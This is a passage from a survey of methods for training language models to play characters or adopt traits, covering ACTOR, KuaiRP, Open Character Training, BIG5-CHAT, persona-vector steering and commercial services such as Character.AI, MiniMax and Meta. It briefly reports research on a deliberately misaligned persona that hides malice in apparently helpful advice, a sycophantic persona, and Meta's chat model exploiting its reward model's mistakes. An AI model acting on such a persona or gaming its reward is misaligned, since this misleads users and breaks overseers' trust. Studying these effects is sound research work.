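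A language model also wrote three alternatives to each action, which fit the situation but not the character. The developers used one of these as the rejected answer in preference training, which gave them 270,856 pairs. To address the weakness in DPO, they added the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha L_{\text{supervised}}$$

The second term rises when the preferred answer becomes less likely, so the model can't do well just by making the rejected answer even less likely. The constant α sets the weight of this term.

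In the test, a model has to pick the real action from the four options, with names and titles removed. One case is recognisably Scrooge, whose clerk arrives late on the day after Christmas. Scrooge has reformed by then and is only pretending to be angry. The original Qwen-2.5-7B picked the option in which he punishes the clerk, as the old Scrooge would. After ACTOR training, it picked the one in which he raises the clerk's salary.

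The developers also ran CoSER's acting test, with a newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, that gave much lower scores.

| Model | Next action, per cent correct | CoSER's acting test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.15 | 7.35 |
| CoSER-8B | 57.41 | 19.79 |
| ACTOR-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.04 | 17.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 76.96 | 24.69 |
| ACTOR-Qwen-2.5-14B | 86.00 | 28.39 |

The first three models share the same base model. CoSER's training on dialogue from novels made it much better at acting out a scene but worse at choosing what a character would do next. ACTOR's training improved both skills, though CoSER-8B still scored slightly higher on CoSER's own test.

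ACTOR also gained 7.0 to 8.9 percentage points on 28 works it wasn't trained on. But the model may have learned to recognise invented options as well as to understand characters. In one published question, a chambermaid has to say whether she will keep a secret. She speaks "greedily", "haughtily" or "eagerly" in the wrong options and simply promises in the right one. In another, the right answer is to behave agreeably, and the alternatives include deferring "slavishly" and showing "open disdain". The developers matched the options for length and form, but they don't report how well a model does when given only the four options, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from understanding the character.

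## KuaiRP and the uses of character models

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used a single novel to build characters for games, whereas CoSER, ArcANE and ACTOR draw on many novels to teach a general skill. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the company's GameMind Lab wanted a model that follows a simple prompt, writes consistently, has learned the novel's world and runs on one consumer graphics card. The model also had to remain able to call tools (other programs), because game characters need them to carry out parts of the gameplay.

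### Twenty-five characters and ten players

The team took the 12 most distinctive characters from the novel and invented 13 more in the same world, to balance the cast by age, gender and personality. Each character has one profile for male players and one for female players, which makes 50 prompts. The profiles follow a fixed template that includes the player's nickname and relationship with the character, so a character can be casual with a friend and formal with a stranger. A profile can also list triggers, such as a word that gets a special reaction.

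Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, simulated the players using ten profiles that imitate internet chat, with emojis, fragments and missing punctuation. Before a player's turn, the program could add a hidden instruction to be uncooperative, change the subject, ask about the novel's world or try to make the character break role.

At first, the team generated 20 dialogues of 15 turns each for every pairing of character and player, and the trained model got much worse after the tenth turn. The team then replaced these with four dialogues each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns, keeping the total at 300 turns per pairing.

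The team also deleted any item in a profile that the character's replies in that dialogue never showed. If a profile says that a character hums when she is nervous, but she never hums in the dialogue, training on that example would teach the model to ignore part of the profile. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Consistency with the novel's characters was 90.9 out of 100 with the deletions and 89.2 without them, and scores typically varied by about two points between runs.

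### What reward adds to imitation

The team first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate dialogues. Training adapters taught the model the format and manner of the dialogues but little about the novel's world, so the team trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B instead. The model's accuracy on questions about that world rose from 1.9 to 38.1 per cent. But its replies grew too long as conversations went on, and it sometimes copied its earlier lines or broke the markup that separates actions from speech.

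Training by imitation is poorly suited to correcting these faults because its loss scores one token at a time, and no single token makes a reply too long or repetitive. Reinforcement learning, which ArcANE also used, scores the complete reply, here with a simple program. The model also learns from its own bad replies, which never appear in a set of good examples.

KuaiRP's reward is 1 if a reply passes three checks and 0 if it fails any of them. The markup must be correct, the speech must be between 1 and 100 characters long, and no sentence may be too similar to one the character has already said. For two sentences *a* and *b*, the program compares *G*(*a*) and *G*(*b*), the sets of two-character sequences they contain:

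$$J(a,b)=\frac{|G(a)\cap G(b)|}{|G(a)\cup G(b)|}$$

A reply fails if this similarity exceeds 0.4 for any pair of sentences.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several replies to the same prompt. If reply *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reply's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model writes eight replies and six pass. Each passing reply gets an advantage of 0.58, which makes it more likely, and each failing reply gets −1.73, which makes it less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Imitation has to come first because the model must already get some replies right.

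Reward training raised the score for length from 77.3 to 100 and the score for variety from 88.1 to 98.0. The team had rewarded both qualities, and the test measures them in much the same way as the reward does. The model's consistency with its characters stayed about the same, which is unsurprising because none of the three checks uses the character profile.

### Starting again from the original model

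Fine-tuning on one novel's world badly damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on a standard test of tool use fell from 24.8 to 12.5, and on one part that requires several calls at once, it fell from 93.0 to 0.5. Reward training didn't repair the damage.

The team therefore went back to the original Qwen3-8B and used the role-play model as its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. In the first stage, the reward for token *y*ₜ is

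$$r_t=\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log P_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3 and the word becomes less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. This training passed on the characters' manner and left the student's tool use intact. It added little knowledge of the novel, because the teacher scores only what the student writes, and the original model almost never writes the novel's names and events.

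The second stage uses only conversations about the novel's world. The student now learns from the teacher's 64 most probable next tokens, so it can pick up a name it would never have produced on its own.

This creates another problem. If the student has begun its reply in a way the teacher never would, the teacher's predictions for the next word are unreliable. The team's remedy is to give each token less weight as disagreement builds up. If *D*ₜ is the total divergence between teacher and student before token *t*, the weight before rescaling is

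$$w_t=\max\left(0.05,\;e^{-0.1D_t}\right)$$

The weight is 0.37 when *D*ₜ is 10 and reaches its minimum at about 30.

| Qwen3-8B after each stage | Consistency with character | Variety | Length | Knowledge of the novel's world | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 61.5 | 93.8 | 1.9 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.9 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 38.1 | 12.5 |
| Reward training | 90.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 34.3 | 12.6 |
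| Distillation, first stage | 90.1 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| Distillation, second stage | 92.1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 24.8 |

Distillation restored the model's tool use and kept most of what it had learned about the novel, though it still answers only a third of the questions correctly. The team credits the weighting with recovering the knowledge, but the 8B model scored 32.9 with and without the weighting, while the 4B model improved from 17.1 to 20.0 with it.

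The gains are also largely specific to this novel. On a wider range of characters, the final model scored 86.1 for consistency, against 85.3 for the original Qwen3-8B and 87.8 for M2-her, a commercial model from MiniMax. Training helped more when players tried to make a character break role, raising the score from 42.5 to 79.4. The same laboratory developed the benchmark, in which a language model plays the user and records which traits the character shows.

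The team repeated the training on the newer Qwen3.5-9B and found no stable improvement. That model already kept to its character profiles well, and the team thinks the training dialogues from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become outdated.

### Rewarding consistency over a conversation

A reward can also measure how well a model stays in character, if a language model does the scoring. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and small-talk partners. General models often play these parts badly. A depressed patient may cheer up after a few turns of advice, and a student may adopt whatever learning style suits the teacher.

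The researchers measured consistency in three ways. One checks each line against the character's description, another checks it against the character's earlier lines, and the third asks questions about the character and compares answers based on the conversation with answers based on the description. They used the first as the reward. For a description *p* and lines *r*₁ to *r*_T, it is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(p,r_t)$$

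where *J* is 1 if an LLM judge finds the line consistent with the description and 0 if not.

During training, the model holds whole conversations with another model, and the judge scores every line. The model is therefore trained to continue from its own earlier lines, including any mistakes in them. In supervised fine-tuning, it always continues a conversation from the training data, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

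This worked better than supervised fine-tuning or learning from a fixed set of good and bad replies. Abdulhai and colleagues say it cut inconsistency by over 55 per cent, but their detailed figures are relative gains in consistency: 58.5 per cent for small talk, 37.6 per cent for patients and 20.6 per cent for students. If the patient model started from the score they report for it elsewhere, the share of its lines that were inconsistent fell from about 34 to 10 per cent.

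The judge agreed with human raters on consistency about 80 per cent of the time, more often than the raters agreed with each other (73 per cent). But this doesn't make the reward a good measure of realism. A patient who repeats the same complaint in every line would score well, and one who gradually responds to good therapy might lose points. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes.

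### Criticism in words

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supplements the score for each reply with a written critique, so the model also learns why a reply was poor. The model drafts a reply, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model tries again with the critique in its prompt. Training compares the two scores, and if the second reply is better, the model becomes more likely to write something like it without the critique. The effect resembles context distillation, which Alibaba's DITTO used. The model in this paper is also called DITTO, but the two are unrelated.

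They trained Qwen3-8B on ten tasks that involve simulating people, two of which concern fictional characters:

| Model | CoSER's acting test | Characters' decisions in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.435 | 0.67 |
| Trained with scores alone | 0.541 | 0.69 |
| Trained with critiques | 0.512 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.659 | 0.87 |

Compared with scores alone, critiques made the model much better at choosing what a character would do but slightly worse at acting out a scene. The average across all ten tasks rose from 0.678 with scores to 0.726 with critiques. In a test where pairs of characters pursue private goals, training with scores alone made the model worse at keeping secrets, and critiques reduced this problem.

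### What people use character models for

Companionship and entertainment are the established uses of character models. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. MiniMax runs one such service, known as Talkie or Xingye, and has been improving its role-play for three years. Character.AI had over 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters in 2025, according to an industry report cited in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang et al.).

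Character models are close to being used in game characters. KuaiRP's triggers, tool calls and short replies are designed for games, but the team doesn't report releasing a game that uses the model.

Teaching through historical figures is still mostly a proposal. A pupil could interview Character-LLM's Beethoven but might believe things the model made up. Universities have begun to try related tools. ASU's *May Release Notes* (2026) announced a pilot of avatars with set personas on CreateAI, Arizona State University's platform for building AI projects, though the tool is for creating personas in general and isn't a history course.

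Character models that professionals can practice with are at the research stage. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work on simulating difficult patients to train medical staff in communication. Their own simulated patients and students are meant mainly for training and testing AI therapists and tutors. They warn against using the models directly in therapy or education without rigorous validation, ethical review and human involvement.

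Social scientists already use language models as stand-ins for people, for instance to replicate classic psychology experiments, but the models aren't a reliable substitute for human participants. Sun and colleagues note that simulated people vary too little, have different biases from real people and sometimes perform better than any human would. Making a character more consistent doesn't solve this problem, because a model can follow a description perfectly even if the description doesn't represent any real person.

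### How the commercial services build their models

*Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes Character.AI's own family of models, the smallest of which has 13 billion weights. The models store numbers in a compact form to reduce running costs. By August 2025 the company was also adapting open models, using feedback from its users to tune them for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence (Pinkston, 2025, *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*). In 2026 it added Lorebook, which lets creators attach places, history and backstories to a character, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

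On 28 April 2026 the company announced Pipsqueak 2, a new default model for free accounts, and promised stronger character consistency and better memory. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users complained of repetition, melodramatic descriptions and replies that just paraphrased the users' own messages. 404 Media notes that the company also tightened its limits on free use, a sign that such a service is expensive to run.

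In a September post, *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), Character.AI said its purpose was to offer new ways to interact with "favorite characters, stories, and communities". The post also announced that the company's chief executive was leaving for Disney and said the app was still online. Less than a year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters (Constantin, *Disney names Character.AI's chief executive as its first CTO*, 2026). By 13 October the company was bankrupt, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning enough revenue (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Disney bid $20 million for the company's AI assets (Lang, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

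MiniMax gives a fuller account of its methods in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her*. Several specialised models write dialogues, playing both the character and the user, while a planning program steers the plot and mood. The company keeps the best of several candidate replies, and an LLM judge periodically rewrites flawed passages. The company then trains M2-her on signals from real users, such as how long they stay and when they ask for a different reply. MiniMax found that session length predicts satisfaction better than the number of turns.

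Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly by such figures, including how long users kept using the app. These tests took a week or more, and a better model could score worse because long-term users disliked any change in a familiar character's voice. The company now also has models talk to each other for 100 turns and counts errors, reasoning that people disagree about what makes a good reply but can usually recognise a bad one. M2-her came first overall in MiniMax's own test, but fifth for storytelling.

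Meta lets users create characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, based on Llama 3.1 70B. In each cycle, Meta collects conversations, trains reward models on annotators' preferences and users' behaviour, and then trains the chat model by imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning.

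### Engagement and fidelity

Nie and colleagues say their goal is to increase engagement. They measure its breadth (how regularly people use the service) and its depth (how much its users use it). In week-long trials that randomly assigned users to versions, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth.

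Engagement, which depends on what the user does, often goes together with fidelity, which depends on whether the reply suits the character. MiniMax found that even obscure characters have loyal users who like their peculiarities, so a model that made every character more average would lose those users. At Meta, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between the second and eighth model versions. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the two aims need not conflict. But their annotators also found and rewrote replies that broke the instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that training for engagement alone makes a character more faithful.

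Staying faithful to a character conflicts with keeping the user engaged when a faithful reply would end the conversation. An irritable Beethoven might tell a visitor to leave him alone. MiniMax tests whether a character offers "hooks" that invite a reply, and Meta chose some of its training replies by predicting whether the user would answer within ten minutes. Beethoven's dismissal would do badly on both measures. Meta's model also became more cheerful, with positive replies rising from about 45 to 60 per cent. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it would be a fault in a melancholy character or a villain.

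An entertainment product also needs more than fidelity. In CharacterGLM's own evaluation, human raters found that GPT-4 kept to the profile better than CharacterGLM but was less engaging. Kuaishou's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* concedes that players often care more about a character being interesting than accurate, and that neither KuaiRP's rewards nor its tests measure how interesting a character is.

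Engagement is also hard to reward directly, because training needs a score for each reply long before anyone knows whether the user will come back. Meta uses reward models to estimate that score, and the chat model can learn to exploit their mistakes. The reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, but with real users, breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now treats any such rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

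## Open Character Training and other methods that set traits

Meta's training made its model more cheerful as a by-product, but developers can also change a model's disposition on purpose. Trait methods do this without giving the model a name, memories or limits on what it may know. The new disposition should show in any conversation. For example, a model trained to be blunt will still explain how to sort a list in Python, but it may also tell the user that their own attempt was poor.

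### The Big Five

Most of this research describes personality using the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists found through factor analysis, a statistical method for working out which descriptions of people tend to go together:

- openness: curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas
- conscientiousness: being organised, reliable and set on one's goals
- extraversion: energy, assertiveness and enjoyment of company
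- agreeableness: kindness, cooperation and consideration for others
- neuroticism: anxiety and a tendency to become stressed

People usually take a personality test by rating their agreement with short statements from 1 to 5. Each trait's score combines the ratings for its statements, after reversing those that count against the trait. Language models can take the same test in character. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the statement "I feel little concern for others". The model disagreed as the gangster Tony Soprano, citing his loyalty to family and friends, but strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*.

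A blunt and solitary composer would score low on agreeableness and extraversion. These scores leave out music and capture bluntness only roughly, since a kind person can also be blunt.

### From ten sentences to a manner

*Open Character Training*, posted in November 2025 by Sharan Maiya and three colleagues, presents a method for changing an assistant's manner. The method is unrelated to Tencent's OpenCharacter, which uses invented people. Anthropic and OpenAI already shape their assistants' characters but don't publish the full details, so the team released its own code, data and models.

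The approach adapts constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. It starts with a constitution of about ten handwritten first-person statements. The team wrote 11 constitutions, each for a different character. Eight mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The other three concern values, and describe a character that puts human flourishing first, a loving character, and a misaligned character that hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

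The first round of training uses DPO on pairs of better and worse answers to the same requests. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the better answers with the constitution in its prompt, and the model being trained writes the worse ones without it. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B this way. The constitution doesn't appear in the training examples, so the model has to learn to show the traits without being given a description of them, much as DITTO's models had to answer without a profile.

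The two answers in each pair also come from different models. The student can therefore pick up GLM's general style along with the traits.

The second round uses text that the partly trained model writes about itself, which the team calls introspection. The model answers ten prompts a thousand times each. One prompt asks for a letter to an earlier version of itself, and another for a Wikipedia-style biography. In its biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts then reinforces the character, including details that are not in the constitution.

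The humorous Llama shows what this second round can add. When asked for a haiku, it wrote "My thoughts are popcorn" after the second round. The original model had written about snow and moonlight, and after the first round it still wrote about snowflakes and winter.

### Which trait does the model choose?

How a model describes itself corresponds only weakly to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues tested its behavior instead. They gave the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted.

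The researchers collected 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits and turned them into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If traits *a* and *b* have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*_b, the predicted probability that the model picks *a* is, on the usual scale,

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points means the model picks *a* about 76 per cent of the time. Each trait appears in roughly 330 pairs, enough to measure large changes.

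Training raised the ratings of the traits in each constitution and lowered the ratings of opposite traits, even though the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour. Both the loving and the flourishing models became less arrogant. The flourishing model put more weight on ethics and less on flattery, while the loving one was gentler. The misaligned model became more argumentative and less remorseful.

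The three base models began with different preferences. Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the constitution leads different models to the same character. But all three learned from the same teacher, GLM, which also served as the judge, so some of the agreement may reflect how GLM portrays a loving assistant. The team acknowledges that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

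### Learning traits from Facebook posts

A developer can instead train a model on the way people with a given trait write. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to prompts that describe things a language model doesn't do, such as "You are the life of the party". Such prompts also often come from the questionnaires that researchers later use to test the model.

Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B on the posts, one for each trait, to write like someone who scores high or low on it. To produce conversations rather than posts, they took 10,000 situations from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5, kept the first speaker's line from each and generated a new reply.

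An ordinary model and an expert write the reply together. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The program adds the two models' logits:

$$z_{\text{combined}}=z_{\text{base}}+\gamma z_{\text{expert}}$$

Turning the sum into probabilities gives

$$P_{\text{combined}}(x)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x)\,P_{\text{expert}}(x)^{\gamma}$$

A token therefore needs a reasonably high probability under both models. Suppose a friend asks for help moving house. The ordinary model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, while the low-agreeableness expert gives them 0.1 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.10, so "No" becomes the more likely first word. With γ = 0, the expert has no effect.

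Each situation received a high and a low reply for each of the five traits, making 100,000 short dialogues. To check the method, the team tested a separate classifier on 1,000 Facebook-style posts. It identified the intended trait level in 80.4 per cent of posts written with the experts and 59.2 per cent of those from a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The classifier was trained on the same Facebook data as the experts, which probably widened the gap.

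Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on the dialogues, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO with a reply showing the opposite trait level as the worse reply. They gave the models two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. The scores below are averages over the five traits, and the ideal is 5 for a model set to high and 1 for a model set to low.

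| Model and method | BFI, high | BFI, low | IPIP-NEO, high | IPIP-NEO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompted | 4.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 8B, supervised | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 8B, DPO | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 70B, prompted | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 70B, supervised | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 70B, DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting. For the larger model, the advantage is real but small, and it appears only for low scores, because prompting alone already brings the high scores close to the maximum. For the smaller model, the results are mixed. The trained models' prompts still included the trait's name and level, so the test doesn't show that their default manner had changed. The better argument for training is that supervised fine-tuning reproduced how traits correlate in real people more closely than prompting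 did.

Changing a model's personality through training can also make it reason worse. The 70B model scored 59.8 on mathematics before training. After DPO, it scored 62.5 with low neuroticism and 22.1 with high neuroticism. Supervised fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, with scores of 65.3 for low neuroticism and 59.4 for high. On average across all the reasoning tests, models with high conscientiousness or low extraversion also did better than those with the opposite traits. Li and colleagues note that this resembles findings about people.

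### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. If a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, a program can shift the activations along it. Runjin Chen and colleagues named such directions persona vectors in 2025. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as a counterpart to character training that needs no retraining.

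Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the method to the Big Five, with separate vectors for the high and low ends of each trait. To find the solitary vector, for example, they had a language model write five pairs of prompts, one of each pair encouraging solitary behaviour and the other suppressing it. It also wrote 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. Qwen2.5-7B answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt while the program recorded its activations. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

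$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{trait}}-\bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at one chosen layer as the model writes:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the trait in answers to the other half of the questions, from 0 to 100:

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
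|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

The model was easy to make outgoing or nervous but hard to make self-interested. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which also seems to explain why general models play egoists badly. The composer would be only partly convincing, because the solitary score was 62 even at the strongest setting.

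Vectors can also be added together. Feng and colleagues found that adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one produced a model that was sociable but less kind. For the composer, a developer could try

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha_1 v_{\text{solitary}}-\alpha_2 v_{\text{compassionate}}$$

This gives predictable results only if the directions are nearly independent, because when two directions overlap, changing one trait also changes the other. Feng and colleagues describe their directions as approximately orthogonal (at right angles), but their nervous and careless vectors point in partly the same direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Bhandari and colleagues that found that Big Five directions depend on one another.

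In another version of the method, the strength can vary during a conversation because the model first predicts how much of each trait the next reply needs. One test character is Marcus, a food truck owner who receives a friendly business offer during a rush. The ordinary model welcomes the offer and suggests postponing it, in calm, orderly paragraphs. The steered model begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator. Across six models, an LLM judge preferred the steered replies 73 to 91 per cent of the time.

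Frising and Balcells found steering much less reliable. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They then used these explanations as character descriptions, recorded the model's activations as it answered ten general questions in character, and fitted a linear regression:

$$s=w^{\top}a+b$$

Here *s* is a trait score, *a* is the average activation for characters with that score, and *b* is a constant. The weights *w* give the direction of the trait. These directions worked well for detecting personality. They also changed which five of ten statements the model picked as suiting it best. But they had little influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override them. When the directions were applied at a strength above 0.4, the model wrote gibberish.

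The two teams steered in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement. Frising and Balcells added their vector at every layer but only at the last token of the input, whereas Feng and colleagues kept adding theirs throughout the reply. Their values of α aren't comparable, because the effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector and the scale of the model's activations.

Persona vectors can also measure a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines an LLM judge's rating with the projection of the model's activations onto the vector, which shows how far the activations already point in the vector's direction. It also tests behaviour, such as how much money the model shares in a game. The behavioural test is useful because a model could sound selfish and still share generously.

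### Training, steering and prompting compared

Feng and colleagues report that on PersonalityBench, a set of questions about everyday situations, Llama 3 8B averaged 9.60 out of 10 with steering and 9.61 with fine-tuning. A single-adjective prompt scored 8.39, and a prompt with a longer description of the trait scored 9.43. Steering's lead over the single-adjective prompt came mostly from openness and neuroticism. On extraversion and agreeableness, the traits that matter for the composer, the single-adjective prompt did very slightly better.

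Maiya and colleagues tested how well a character withstands attempts to remove it. They added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests, then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Characters created by a prompt often disappeared. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and the fully trained models did best on average.

In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after the first round of training and from 0.86 to 0.95 after both rounds. Training on the introspective texts therefore seems to help the model take on its character even when the conversation began without it.

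This persistence can be a disadvantage. One of the added instructions is to use a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic after receiving it has not done what the user wanted. A company may value persistence more in a safety-conscious assistant than in a comic one.

GLM 4.5 Air also compared pairs of answers and chose the more coherent one, given the persona. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model, in per cent:

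| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| Steering | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| First round of training only | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

For Gemma, training's lead over prompting is about the size of its standard error, so training may add little beyond prompting. Steering sometimes produced nonsense. When a user suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic replied in long strings of capitals and hyphens, while the one trained to be sarcastic made a dry remark about YouTube comments.

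The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering, because Maiya and colleagues condensed a whole constitution into one direction and applied it across most of the model's layers, whereas Feng and colleagues steered one trait at a time, at a single layer. Maiya and colleagues also had to set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Training has a practical advantage here, since the same procedure worked on all three models without such adjustment.

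Maiya and colleagues say that their training hardly affected general ability, except in the misaligned models. This is mostly true of the scores they report, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and 47.4 with the loving one. The misaligned Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67.4 to 53.9, perhaps because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers.

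### One composer, two methods

Suppose a developer wants a blunt and solitary composer. An identity method and a trait method would produce quite different models:

| | Identity method | Trait method |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer specifies | A life, for instance Beethoven's: his father, his deafness, his work and his way of speaking | Low agreeableness and low extraversion, or ten sentences about being curt and preferring to be alone |
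| Where it is stored | In the model's weights, an adapter or a profile in the prompt | In the model's weights, an adapter or a vector added as the model writes |
| What carries over to new questions | His memories, voice and ignorance of later events | His manner, whatever the subject |
| How researchers measure success | Knowledge of the character, consistency and staying within his time | Ratings of the trait, questionnaires and choices |
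| How it tends to fail | Invented facts, modern knowledge and a temper that is too mild | Exaggeration, resistance from safety training and lost accuracy |

If a visitor asks who taught it the piano, the identity model should describe the character's lessons with his father, and may also invent a teacher. The trait model has no such past and might say so, as the sarcastic Llama did when it called itself "just code running on servers somewhere". If the visitor asks for help with a spreadsheet, the identity model should respond with confusion, while the trait model should fix the formula without pleasantries.

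If the visitor plays the composer a dull sonata and asks for his opinion, the trait model has the advantage because it was trained on blunt answers to many kinds of request. The identity model has to infer his response from his life, and its answer may be as polite as the underlying assistant's. Making a model harsher is also risky, because harmful traits can spread beyond the situations in the training data.

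The developer could also combine the methods by steering a Beethoven model towards bluntness. The two families already overlap, because one of the ten introspective prompts in *Open Character Training* asks the model to describe its "personal backstory (lore) in detail". This trait method therefore also trains the model on a short life story of its own.

### Personality tests for characters

Identity methods should also produce the right disposition. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *InCharacter* by giving 14 psychological questionnaires to models playing 32 well-known characters, mostly from *Harry Potter*, *The Big Bang Theory* and similar works. They took the correct answers from votes on a fan website and ratings by people who knew the characters.

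Role-play models often answer personality questionnaires badly. A model playing Zhongli, a cultured figure from the game *Genshin Impact*, might strongly disagree that he values art, then speak warmly about it in conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore turned each questionnaire statement into an open question, asked each question in a separate conversation, and had another language model rate the personality shown in the answers.

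When GPT-4 interviewed the models, the results matched the character on 76.6 per cent of Big Five dimensions, compared with 63.3 per cent when the models rated themselves. They matched on every dimension for 31.2 per cent of characters, compared with 7.3 per cent for self-ratings. Each dimension counts only as high or low, so guessing would be right about half the time.

The next table compares different role-play models, with GPT-3.5 as the interviewer. 16 Personalities is a popular test similar to Myers-Briggs.

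| Model | Big Five, per cent correct | 16 Personalities, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 79.3 |
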